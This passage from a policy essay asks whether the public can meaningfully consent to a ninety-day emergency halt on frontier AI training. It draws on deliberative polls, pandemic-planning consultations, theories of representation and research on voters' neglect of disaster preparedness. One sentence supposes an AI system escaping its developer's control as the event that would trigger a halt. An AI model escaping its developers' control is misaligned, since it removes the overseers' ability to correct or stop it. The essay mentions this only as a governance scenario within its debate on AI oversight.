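Zaller, whose work with Feldman supports the sceptics, later gave the public more credit. Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explained opinion largely as a product of messages from political elites. Twenty years later, Zaller wrote that the core model was still sound but that the book had neglected opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that people may struggle to express in a survey. The examples included racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. In 1963, President Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls did not show such strong feeling.

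Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right, but admits to having no strong evidence for the revised account as a whole. Zaller did not accept that correcting for measurement error had refuted the earlier work, arguing that such corrections can remove real ambivalence along with the error.

A wish to keep machines under human control could be a conviction of this kind. People might hold it firmly for years without thinking about a danger threshold or a ninety-day order. When asked about the halt, they would then be applying that conviction to an unfamiliar rule, and they could guess wrongly what the rule does, like the people who judged fictitious bills. In an example from Smith, people backed the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure American law on bank regulation, because they thought it was a programme to curb inflation.

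The same reasoning about the halt would be that AI should stay under human control, a ninety-day halt would keep it there, and so the halt is right. A poll that finds overwhelming support for human control shows only that people accept the first step. The second step is a factual claim that could be false, for example if laboratories abroad carried on training. Other values can also conflict with the halt, since someone who wants AI under human control may be just as determined not to let a minister shut down a company without a court's approval.

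Still, people can accept a ninety-day halt without having chosen that number themselves. Alwin and Krosnick draw on an older theory that an attitude covers a range of acceptable positions, called a latitude of acceptance, rather than a single point. A person who would accept any halt of between one and six months has no particular attachment to ninety days, and may give different answers to survey questions that require an exact figure. That person can still consent to the ninety-day rule if its other terms are also acceptable.

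Yes-or-no questions are especially bad at recording conditional opinions. Alwin and Krosnick give the example of someone who thinks abortion should be legal only if the mother's life is in danger, and who has no good answer when asked simply whether they favour or oppose legal abortion. Similarly, someone who wants a halt only after an AI system has escaped its developer's control may answer yes to "Should the government halt AI training?" one month and no the next without changing their view.

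People who consent to a value therefore consent to a rule only if they believe the rule would serve that value and can accept its terms. Pollsters could check both by asking what people think the halt would achieve, how long a halt they would accept, who they would let decide on it, and whether they would still support it if foreign laboratories kept going. Someone who firmly supports human control but rejects the halt on learning that a single official could order it has not consented to the rule.

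## The case that organised deliberation can produce informed consent

An ordinary poll gives respondents no chance to learn how the ninety-day halt would work before they answer. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that researchers should give a random sample of citizens that chance. Their answers would be the best available evidence of what the whole public would think if it had studied the question.

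Fishkin and other deliberative democrats blame public ignorance on people's circumstances, not their abilities. One voter among millions has almost no effect on the outcome, and so has little reason to spend evenings reading about danger thresholds. Political scientists call this choice not to study rational ignorance. In a discussion group of a dozen, one person's argument can change other people's minds, which makes studying worthwhile.

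### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe how Fishkin's method, deliberative polling, works in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Researchers draw a random sample that matches the population on the main demographic traits, and survey it before anyone has seen any material. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other checks a briefing that gives the best arguments for and against each proposal. For the halt, the briefing would have to cover both the danger of an unsafe system and what would be lost by stopping work on a useful one.

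The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend. Organisers assign them at random to small groups, led by moderators who don't share their opinions. Each group discusses the arguments and agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. At the end, everyone answers the original questionnaire again in private. The groups don't have to reach agreement and nobody votes by show of hands, which reduces the pressure to follow the majority. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without reading the briefing or attending, so researchers can separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of the news.

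Reading alone doesn't seem to be enough. When researchers examined the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Citizens' juries, which have up to about two dozen members, and citizens' assemblies, which can have more than a hundred and meet over several weekends, use similar methods but produce joint recommendations. Their size limits how precisely they can measure public opinion. A jury of twelve can show which arguments persuade people, but not what share of the public those arguments would persuade. If the public is evenly divided, a random sample of 500 people will come within about 4 percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. The margin is about 15 points with 40 people and about 28 with 12.

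### How far opinions moved, and for how long

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and support for continuing a programme that protects people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. Opinions in the control group barely changed. The two parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply, though not on the Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy.

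People who began at the extremes moved furthest. Republicans who had rated the refugee proposal 10 out of 10 gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards. Random error alone would have lowered these top scores somewhat, but Fishkin and colleagues found that almost all the changes on immigration were still significant when they compared participants with the control group.

Most of the new opinions did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single left-right score. Ten months later, the scores had moved much of the way back towards their starting points, and the weekend no longer had a clear effect compared with the control group.

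Participants remained more engaged in politics than the control group. They followed the 2020 campaign more closely, and more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress. They also favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this gap to the weekend in Dallas. However, a model they built from the control group predicted most participants' choices well from their answers before the weekend, which suggests that part of the gap already existed.

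They also argue that a public consultation can still serve its purpose if opinions later revert, because it is meant to find out what people conclude while the arguments are fresh, and memories fade once people return to their usual friends and news. That is a good answer if the government acts within weeks, but a much weaker one for advance consent, because the emergency may come years later, when the people who approved the halt may no longer support it.

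Researchers could learn more by bringing the same people back and giving them the same arguments again. If participants returned to the opinions they held at the end of the first weekend, they would have a settled judgement that an ordinary survey had not detected. If they reached different conclusions, the first result probably depended on the particular weekend.

### Pandemic plans discussed before 2020

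In 2006, more than a decade before COVID-19, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used public deliberation in real contingency planning. It wanted to know whether the public would accept disruptive measures to slow an influenza pandemic until a vaccine was ready. The Keystone Center's *The Public Engagement Project on Community Control Measures for Pandemic Influenza* (2007) describes day-long meetings of 259 citizens in four cities, followed by a two-day meeting of about 50 representatives of affected organisations. The citizens questioned experts, discussed a scenario in which the disease had not yet reached the United States, and voted on five measures.

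| Measure | Seattle | Lincoln | Average of four cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage sick people to stay at home | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Change work patterns | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Cancel large gatherings | 79% | 100% | 95% |
| Close schools and large day care centres | 78% | 96% | 84% |
| Encourage healthy contacts of sick people to stay at home | 77% | 92% | 83% |
| All five measures | 30% | 96% | 64% |

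These figures show that informed people can accept serious disruption in advance, but we can't infer from them what share of Americans would have, because the organisers did not draw a random sample. Most participants heard about the meetings by email through groups they belonged to. About 34 percent had finished graduate school, compared with 5 percent of the local population. The Keystone Center could not explain why Seattle and Lincoln differed so much.

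Participants wanted the measures to start early. On average, 44 percent chose the moment when the disease first reached the United States, and only 15 percent wanted to wait until it reached their own community. A participant in Syracuse expected the health authorities to announce when that moment had come. That moment is easier to identify with a virus, because a laboratory can confirm the first case, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI system had passed a danger threshold.

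Their support also depended on practical help. Citizens worried that people who stayed at home would lose wages or jobs, and many doubted that the government could carry out the plan competently. The representatives turned these concerns into thirteen recommendations, including a new kind of pandemic leave that would protect workers from being fired. The report warned that people might not comply if the authorities ignored the recommendations.

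People in Adelaide attached similar conditions in 2008. Braunack-Mayer, Street and colleagues (2010), in *Including the public in pandemic planning*, gave twelve residents six short scenarios about quarantine and social distancing. In one, a man under a quarantine order wants to attend his wife's funeral. In another, the state premier considers closing schools five weeks before final exams, when there are few local cases. The group unanimously supported quarantine for a traveller who might have been exposed on a flight, provided she had enough support at home, but was divided on the other five scenarios.

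Nearly all of them agreed that the government would owe people in quarantine several kinds of support, including at least part of their lost income, a guaranteed return to work and food parcels. If it provided this support, eleven of the twelve would accept fines for people who broke the rules, and half would accept prison.

The Americans mostly approved a broad package, while the Australians, who considered particular people, mostly disagreed. The groups differed in too many ways for a firm comparison, but the contrast fits the sceptics' suspicion that agreement to a general plan weakens once people see how it would work. A deliberation on the ninety-day halt should therefore include particular cases, such as a hospital waiting for a new medical model when the order comes.

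Deliberation changed American plans for rationing vaccines. In the 2005 project described in *Citizen Voices on Pandemic Flu Choices*, participants gave first priority to keeping society functioning. The government's initial guidance, which relied mainly on medical experts, instead favoured people at the highest risk of dying. After a second round of public meetings, the final guidance in 2008 moved workers in critical occupations up the list.

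Any influence on the response to COVID-19 is much harder to trace. The CDC cited the 2006 meetings in its planning guidance but did not adopt the thirteen recommendations, leaving practical support to local communities. In 2020, American authorities closed schools and cancelled gatherings, measures much like those the participants had accepted. Congress created emergency paid leave only that March, after the virus had arrived, and excluded private employers with 500 or more workers. If the government had cited the 2006 votes as consent to the restrictions, it would have been relying on an agreement whose conditions it had not met in time.

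The vaccine discussions had assumed a pandemic as severe as that of 1918, which killed many young adults. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, so in December 2020 federal advisers reasonably put nursing-home residents in the first group for vaccination, alongside health workers. People's judgements about an imagined emergency may therefore be a poor guide to the real one, even if they were well informed.

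### Deliberations on advanced AI

Several groups have deliberated about AI since late 2025, but a deliberation on AI in general is not consent to a halt. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, each with a control group. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The law covers predictive systems and not generative AI, so a minister could learn nothing from approval of its rules about public views on a sudden jump in the capabilities of frontier models.

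The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals on governing AI. With only 40 members, even a clear majority for a proposal would be weak evidence of how the wider population would split after the same discussions.

Project Save the World, a group whose members study global dangers, considered stopping AI development. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes five weekly sessions for members who registered and promised to read in advance. According to the magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, the group thought developers should ideally pause until they could build safer goals into AI systems, but judged a pause "unrealistic" for practical and economic reasons, since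 important projects already relied on AI.

These volunteers were already interested in global risks, and they considered a pause that would begin without waiting for an emergency. The ninety-day halt would begin only if a system passed the threshold, so people who reject an immediate pause as impractical could consistently accept it. They could also reject it because they doubt anyone would detect the danger in time.

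Another problem with a deliberative poll on the halt is that somebody has to write the scenario. In the 2006 pandemic meetings, organisers told participants what to assume about the severity of the pandemic and the effectiveness of the control measures. Epidemiologists could base such assumptions on earlier outbreaks, but no one has seen a ninety-day halt to frontier training. If the briefing stated that a halt would remove the danger, it would settle much of the question before the discussion began. Organisers could address this by giving groups different assumptions, for example by telling half of them that laboratories abroad would carry on training. If support collapsed in those groups, the government would know that the public's consent depended on an international agreement.

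### Whether a few can consent for everyone else

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that participants in such events may reach good judgements, but denies that this gives anyone else a reason to obey them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont points out that advocates claim both that a mini-public resembles the population and that its members have improved their opinions. These claims conflict by the end of a successful weekend, because the participants no longer think like the rest of the population.

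After the Dallas weekend, only 34 percent of Republican participants wanted fewer refugees, but there is no reason to think that Republicans who stayed at home changed their minds. If the government had announced that Republicans now accepted the existing number, most Republicans could truthfully have replied that they did not. A voter who did not attend also cannot tell whether they would have joined the new majority or the 34 percent. Lafont calls it blind deference when citizens accept a panel's verdict without considering its reasons.

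This is a strong objection to treating a mini-public's approval as the public's own consent. In Faden and Beauchamp's account, the patient personally authorises an operation, and a well-informed stranger of the same age and sex can't authorise it for them. The objection is weaker against using the verdict as advice, and Lafont agrees that mini-publics can usefully alert the public to questions it has neglected.

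Many defenders ask for no more than that. Fishkin and colleagues describe a sample's considered judgement as a recommendation. A government that followed one could honestly say that a representative group had studied the halt and approved it, but it would still need authority from a law or a vote.

Another reply is to let the public vote on what the panel proposes. British Columbia did this after an assembly of about 160 citizens spent much of 2004 studying electoral systems and recommended a new one. In the 2005 referendum, nearly 58 percent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 percent required. Fred Cutler and other political scientists who surveyed voters found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. This is some evidence that outsiders can trust a panel of ordinary citizens, although people who chose to learn about the assembly may have already been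 more open to reform.

This trust was neither universal nor lasting. When British Columbia held a second referendum on the same system in 2009, support fell to 39 percent. In Ontario, where another citizens' assembly had recommended a different system, 63 percent of voters rejected it in 2007. Voters who were not on a panel do not feel bound by its decision, and its influence may fade once it is no longer in the news. If a panel approved the halt in a quiet year, voters could well have forgotten it by the time the order came.

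Participants in the pandemic projects saw the same difficulty. The Adelaide forum thought the government had a duty to tell people about the risks and how to prepare. CIDRAP's *Public weighs in on pandemic vaccine allocation plan* quotes the summary of an American dialogue, which warned that citizens would be "enraged" unless someone adjusted their expectations before a pandemic. Publicity would at least let outsiders examine the panel's reasons and object in time.

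The most ambitious reply is to extend deliberation to everybody. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday before a presidential election, on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups. An automated online platform at Stanford has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups, and Fishkin and colleagues say that in theory it could take any number. If most adults took part, Lafont's objection would lose much of its force. But the platform doesn't remove the reason for rational ignorance, since a person invited to spend a weekend discussing a hypothetical halt would still have only one vote among millions. Organisers can pay a few hundred people to attend, as the Adelaide researchers did with up to 300 Australian dollars each, but paying a whole electorate would cost billions.

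## Whether electing the planners is enough

Most voters will never spend a weekend studying a training halt, and defenders of electoral delegation don't think they need to. In their view, voters choose the people who make the plans and can remove them if the plans turn out badly.

### The argument for delegation

Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of representatives who use their own judgment in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. The city had just elected him to the British Parliament, along with another new member who had promised to obey voters' instructions. Burke replied that voters' wishes deserve great weight, but "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Political theorists call such a representative a trustee.

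Burke also objected to decisions in which "the determination precedes the discussion". A referendum that decided on the halt years in advance would have this flaw, because nobody could yet have heard the evidence about the AI system in question. A statute that triggered a halt automatically would have the same flaw, even though elected representatives wrote it. A follower of Burke should therefore prefer a plan under which an official has to judge the danger at the time, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

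The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought less of voters. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he defined democracy as a method by which leaders gain the power to decide through a "competitive struggle for the people's vote". He thought voters should then let the winners govern, and he disapproved even of bombarding them with letters and telegrams. He also thought a democracy could reasonably suspend the competition for leadership in an emergency, as the Roman republic did when it appointed a dictator. His condition was that the suspension have a time limit or end with the emergency. The halt is a much smaller power, and its ninety-day expiry would meet that condition.

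Neither Burke nor Schumpeter claimed that voters consent to particular measures. A minister who followed either could say that voters chose the government that planned the halt, but not that the public had agreed to the halt.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argued that elections alone do not make someone a good representative. Some theorists define representation by the authority voters give at the start, and others by the account representatives must give at the end. Pitkin objected that neither definition explains what representatives should do in between. In her view, they should act in their constituents' interest and be responsive to them, so they may go against constituents' wishes only if they can give a good explanation. People often have no wishes about a subject, but representatives must be ready to respond once they do. On this account, Congress could write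 the halt into law while the public ignored it, but would owe people an explanation if they objected in the third week.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015) argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while politicians and experts faithfully find the means. Few people have time to acquire the specialised knowledge needed to choose means, but there are no experts on aims whose authority everyone could accept. So citizens would decide how much delay in useful technology they would accept for protection against a disaster, and officials would define the danger threshold and choose the ninety days. Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that, in practice, citizens would mostly pick from packages of aims put together by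 parties and civic groups.

These ideas support the following argument:

1. Citizens cannot study every emergency that a government should plan for.
2. By voting, they authorise officials to plan for them.
3. They can remove those officials, who therefore have a reason to plan well.
4. So a contingency plan can be legitimate even if the public has paid no attention to it.

The British government's National Risk Register listed 89 serious risks in 2023. A citizen who spent two hours on each would need more than four working weeks, but could easily study two or three of them. Lack of time therefore excuses people from studying most emergency plans, but not the few with the highest stakes.

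Public inattention is also harmful because it leaves more influence to those who do follow an issue. Christiano's *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019) draws on the economist Anthony Downs's idea that politicians listen most to those who follow what they do, who tend to be affluent and educated. AI companies would read every clause of a bill on training halts. If nobody else did, the companies could shape the rule meant to restrain them.

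### Choosing whom to trust

People rely on doctors and mechanics without understanding medicine or engines, and Christiano argues that they can use politics in the same way. Voters need reliable shortcuts, such as the endorsement of a group whose interests they know.

California provided a good test in November 1988, when voters faced five competing ballot measures on insurance. Insurers backed some of them and fought another, which came from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Insurers spent $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia used an exit poll to find out what voters knew about the measures, whether they knew which ones insurers supported, and how they had voted.

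Among voters who knew the insurers' position, support for each measure differed by no more than 3 percentage points between people who knew a lot about the measures and people who knew little. Among people who knew little about the measures, support differed by 7 to 47 points depending on whether they knew the insurers' position. Knowing this one fact apparently allowed badly informed people to vote much like well-informed ones. The poll cannot fully establish this, because people who knew the insurers' position may have differed from other voters in other ways.

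Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, tested whether San Diego voters in 2008 voted for what they wanted. Lupia had compared badly informed voters with well-informed ones, but had not checked this for either group. Burnett and colleagues asked 1,002 people leaving the polls whether they favoured much more renewable energy even if electricity prices rose. Later in the same interview, they asked how people had voted on Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. Of the 717 people in the main analysis, 26.4 percent had voted against their stated preference. People who knew that the utilities opposed the measure were no more likely to vote in line with their preference than those who didn't, and neither were those who knew basic facts about the measure.

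This result is weaker than it looks. Only 2.4 percent of voters answered all three knowledge questions correctly, so the estimates for small groups were very imprecise. Among supporters of renewable energy, the predicted share voting in line with their preference was 62 percent for the best-informed group and 36 percent for a group that knew two of the three facts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Burnett and colleagues also acknowledge that some supporters of renewable energy may have voted no because they thought the measure was badly designed.

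Shortcuts help only under certain conditions, which Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) sets out in a mathematical model developed with McCubbins. In the model, a voter chooses between two options after hearing advice from a speaker who may lie. If nothing forces the speaker to be honest, the voter will follow the advice only if the speaker might know something useful and is more likely than not to share the voter's interests.

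Suppose that the halt is equally likely to be good or bad for a voter, and that a candidate has a 90 percent chance of knowing which. A candidate who knows will tell the truth if their interests match the voter's and lie if they conflict, while one who does not know will be right half the time. If there is an 80 percent chance that their interests match, the advice will be right 77 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). If the chance is only 40 percent, the advice will be right 41 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A voter who thinks the chance is 80 percent when it is really 40 percent will confidently follow advice that is wrong more often than right.

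Self-interested speakers can still give voters useful information if they face penalties for lying or a good chance that someone will check their claims. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, found that rational voters who lack trustworthy cues can help bring about the result they like least, which gives well-funded groups a chance to influence the outcome.

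Cues about candidates can be much vaguer than cues about ballot measures. During the 1976 campaign, President Ford bit into a tamale without removing the husk, and the political scientist Samuel Popkin thought this gave Mexican Americans a sensible reason to distrust him. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, doubted that the mistake reliably showed Ford cared less about their concerns than Ronald Reagan did.

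A voter choosing someone to plan for an AI emergency has few good cues. Party labels don't help much while members of both parties sponsor the FRONTIER Act. General trust in the government, which Swiss voters seem to have relied on in 2013, does not show whether a candidate understands frontier training or depends on AI companies for donations. Endorsements from safety researchers and AI companies, or a public register of the companies' donations, would probably help more.

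### What an election authorises

A voter can pick the right candidate without approving that candidate's plan for a halt. An election combines many issues into one choice, so a candidate can win even if each of their positions, taken alone, would lose a majority vote. In this example, voters care equally about three issues and choose the candidate they agree with on more of them.

| Share of voters | Agree on the halt with | Agree on taxes with | Agree on hospitals with | Vote for |
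|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | A | B | A |
| 20% | A | B | A | A |
| 20% | B | A | A | A |
| 40% | B | B | B | B |
| **Total for A** | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** | **60%** |

Candidate A wins easily, although 60 percent of voters disagree with A about the halt. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Real elections are rarely this simple, but most voters will not choose a candidate because of a training halt, so the winner can learn little from the result about voters' views on a halt.

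Saying nothing against a published plan can be tacit consent, but only under certain conditions, which the philosopher A. John Simmons set out in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). If the chair of a company board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have consented by keeping quiet. They knew that the chair was asking for their agreement, they had time and an easy way to object, they knew when the chance would end, and they would not have suffered badly for speaking up. Someone who has never heard of the danger threshold does not meet even the first of these conditions. A government could come closer by announcing the plan prominently and inviting objections until a fixed date, though the silence of people who missed the announcement would still not be consent.

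Voting does not always express consent, either. In another of Simmons's examples, condemned prisoners may vote on whether to die by firing squad or lethal injection. Those who choose the firing squad have stated a preference but have not consented to their execution. Similarly, someone who votes for the less alarming of two candidates has not necessarily accepted either one's emergency powers.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as a waiver. A patient who agrees to an operation sets aside, for that operation only, the surgeon's normal duty not to cut people open. The waiver covers the procedure as the surgeon described it, not everything that follows from it. A vote for a candidate is much too vague to be such a waiver. The halt would also burden AI companies most, and the public cannot waive their rights for them.

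The government's authority to order a halt must therefore come from a properly made law. This supports the delegation view as an account of legitimacy, since elected legislators can pass such a law while most people are paying attention to other things. To claim that the public has consented, the government would also need evidence that people understood the halt and had reached a judgement about it.

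### Whether removal protects anyone

Delegation also depends on voters being able to punish bad planners. Burke's career shows that they may only partly succeed. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke angered the city's voters so much that he clearly could not win again in 1780. He withdrew, accepted a safe seat from a patron, and stayed in Parliament until 1794.

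Under the FRONTIER Act, voters could not directly remove the Secretary of Commerce, who would have ordered the halt, because the president appoints the Secretary. They could vote against the president, but a president in a second term cannot run again. They could still vote against the president's party, perhaps two years after the halt had ended.

Voters would also have to know whether the decision was a good one. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values-Only Voting?*, the philosopher Jason Brennan makes this objection to Christiano by comparing citizens to a yacht owner who cannot sail but can at least see whether the captain has reached Bermuda. Voters, however, often cannot tell whether the party they elected has succeeded. If they elect a party to reduce unemployment and unemployment doubles, the party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in terrible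 conditions.

A halt would be even harder to judge. If the government stopped training for ninety days and no disaster followed, voters would struggle to tell whether the halt had prevented one or there had never been any danger. Voters seldom reward politicians for preparing for disasters that don't happen, so a minister could expect complaints about the cost and little thanks.

The best reply is that removal works mainly as a deterrent. Officials who expect to face the voters have a reason to behave well before the election, even if voting them out would come too late to undo any harm. But the worst an election can do to a minister is remove them from office, however great the harm to everyone else.

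Suppose a dangerous AI system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that would do the public 1,000 units of harm, and a halt would remove the danger but do 10 units of harm. The expected harm from doing nothing is 50 units, so the public would be much better off with the halt. Now suppose the minister has a 30 percent chance of losing office over an unpopular halt, and would certainly lose office after a disaster. Doing nothing carries only a 5 percent risk of losing office, so a minister who cared only about staying in power would do nothing. A conscientious minister would order the halt anyway, but the public would then be relying on the minister's character to overcome the electoral incentive to do nothing.

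Removal is more useful against an unnecessary halt, since training can start again, but some losses would still be permanent. A small company might go bankrupt, or a patient might die waiting for a treatment that a new model would have helped to find. If the government failed to order a halt and a catastrophe followed, a later election would be too late for the people killed.

### Contesting the decision in time

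The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different safeguard in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. In his view, government power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively challenge its decisions at any time, whether or not they consented to them. Courts, legislative hearings, ombudsmen and a free press give them ways to do this between elections.

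This requires much less public attention than advance consent does, because a few companies, campaigners or journalists can bring a challenge on behalf of many people. Christiano relies on something similar. Christiano's theory originally required only that officials pursue citizens' aims. Christiano later accepted the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija's criticism that citizens also need reasonable confidence that officials are doing so. Christiano now adds that citizens must be able to respond when that confidence fails. Competition between parties and scrutiny by experts should set off "alarm bells" when, for example, a party relies on bad science, and citizens can notice the alarm without understanding the science.

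Such a warning can reach the public through a chain of people who each understand part of the problem. In Christiano's example, which Ivanković quotes, an economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to politicians and journalists, who explain it to everyone else. For the halt, the chain would have to start with someone who had seen the test results. If only the developer and the Secretary of Commerce had seen them, independent experts could not warn the public, and citizens would have to defer as blindly as Lafont fears they would defer to a mini-public.

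A company appealing a ninety-day halt would also need a hearing within days, because a court that took a year to hear the appeal would be no help. Challenging a failure to act is harder still, because there may be no order to appeal against and the public may not know that a system has passed the threshold.

One remedy would be to have an independent panel, rather than a minister facing re-election, decide whether an AI system was dangerous enough to justify a halt. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, points out that the deliberative and democratic parts of deliberative democracy often conflict, and defends giving some decisions to bodies that elected politicians do not directly control. Panel members would not have to worry about losing votes if they ordered a halt, but voters could not remove them. The case for the panel therefore depends on how easily people could challenge its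 findings.

### Asking only about aims and limits

As a middle course between full public study and full delegation, the public could consider only the aims and outer limits of an emergency power. People would need to consider whether preventing a disaster could justify stopping frontier training at all, who should be able to order a stop, how long it could last without fresh approval, and whether a court could end it. A parliament or a public consultation could settle these points years ahead and leave the rest, including the technical definition of the danger threshold, to officials.

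This is a realistic amount to ask, and it would make consent specific where that matters most. If people had clearly accepted a ninety-day limit, a government that renewed the halt indefinitely could not claim their consent.

But people cannot choose between aims without knowing roughly what they would have to give up for each. Brennan makes this point about protecting the environment and promoting economic growth, and it applies equally to AI safety. Someone might give safety absolute priority until they learned that a halt would delay a cancer drug, or might accept the delay more readily after learning that it would be short. Ivanković adds that the way a choice is presented can affect which values people express. Christiano agrees, and concedes that when people are not paying close attention, others can easily manipulate their mental shortcuts. Questions about aims and limits would therefore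 have to include realistic trade-offs and, preferably, opponents' arguments.

### Ratifying the halt afterwards

Another compromise is to let officials act first and require approval soon afterwards. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament, but the regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and expire after thirty days even if approved. For the training halt, the law could let the Secretary of Commerce order the first thirty days without Congress and require Congress to approve the other sixty.

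If the halt lapses unless Congress approves it, its supporters have to make the case for it in public. But if it continues unless Congress rejects it, a distracted or divided Congress could let it run for the full ninety days without ever deciding that it was justified.

The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, suggests a further condition. If an agent signs a contract without permission, the client can ratify it later, but under American law the ratification generally does not bind a client who did not know the material facts. By the same standard, Congress could not properly ratify the halt on the Secretary's word alone. Members would need to see the evidence that the system was dangerous, in a closed session if necessary.

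Later approval has an advantage over advance consent, since people would be judging an actual AI system and could already see some of the losses. They might also be frightened, or relieved that nothing had happened, and either feeling could distort their judgement. Approval in the fifth week would not show that the public had agreed beforehand, and if the public refused, people would still have lost weeks of work.

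Ordinary ratification also doesn't cover the most dangerous mistake, failing to order a halt, because a government that does nothing has no order to submit for approval. The law could partly fix this by requiring the Secretary to report to Congress whenever a system passed the threshold and to explain any decision not to order a halt. Congress could then overrule the Secretary while there was still time to stop the training.

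## How much attention people pay to disasters before they happen

People cannot form a settled judgement about an emergency they have never considered. Researchers have studied how much attention people pay in advance by looking at how they vote, whether they buy insurance, and whether they keep supplies at home. Many conclude that the public shows preparedness apathy, meaning that people take little interest in preparing for disasters that have not happened and politicians gain little from doing so. These two problems do not always occur together, and there is stronger evidence that politicians gain little than that people take little interest.

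### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They examined whether the president's party did better when a county had received more of either in the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the results.

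When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. On average, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending an extra 1 percent (about $6.7 million) on it over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because flood defences last for years, Healy and Malhotra also added the savings from later cycles, allowing for interest and wear, which brought the total to about $15 for each dollar spent.

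Other researchers often repeat the $15 figure, but it is imprecise. Given the margin of error in the damage estimate, a dollar could have saved anywhere from under $2 to about $13 in the first cycle. Governments also tend to fund the most urgent projects first, so an extra dollar would probably save less than the average dollar did.

Voters therefore give politicians little incentive to prepare. A president can expect about 3,700 extra votes from spending $100 million on relief after a flood, but none from spending the same amount on flood defences. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness. To be ready for a training halt, a government would have to rehearse the order with the laboratories and hire people who can test frontier models, and it might get no credit for either.

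Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters ignored spending on disaster preparedness. Voters ignored projects even when they began and ended within one president's term, so uncertainty about whom to credit was probably not the main reason. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not shared relief, such as money for clearing debris, so they may have been responding to cheques rather than to relief in general. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward that too.

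### Whether voters are indifferent or uninformed

Election results don't show whether voters don't care about prevention or never hear about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent would prioritize prevention over relief and 20 percent would do the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness.

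This is strong evidence that people are not indifferent, but it does not show that they pay attention. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done, which voters in a real election often don't know. Thirty percent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words before the survey mentioned it, but only after a question had prompted them to think about disaster spending. Both studies can be right if people favour prevention when somebody raises it but seldom notice whether their government has done any. Similarly, many people could sincerely support a halt while hardly anyone knows what the plan says.

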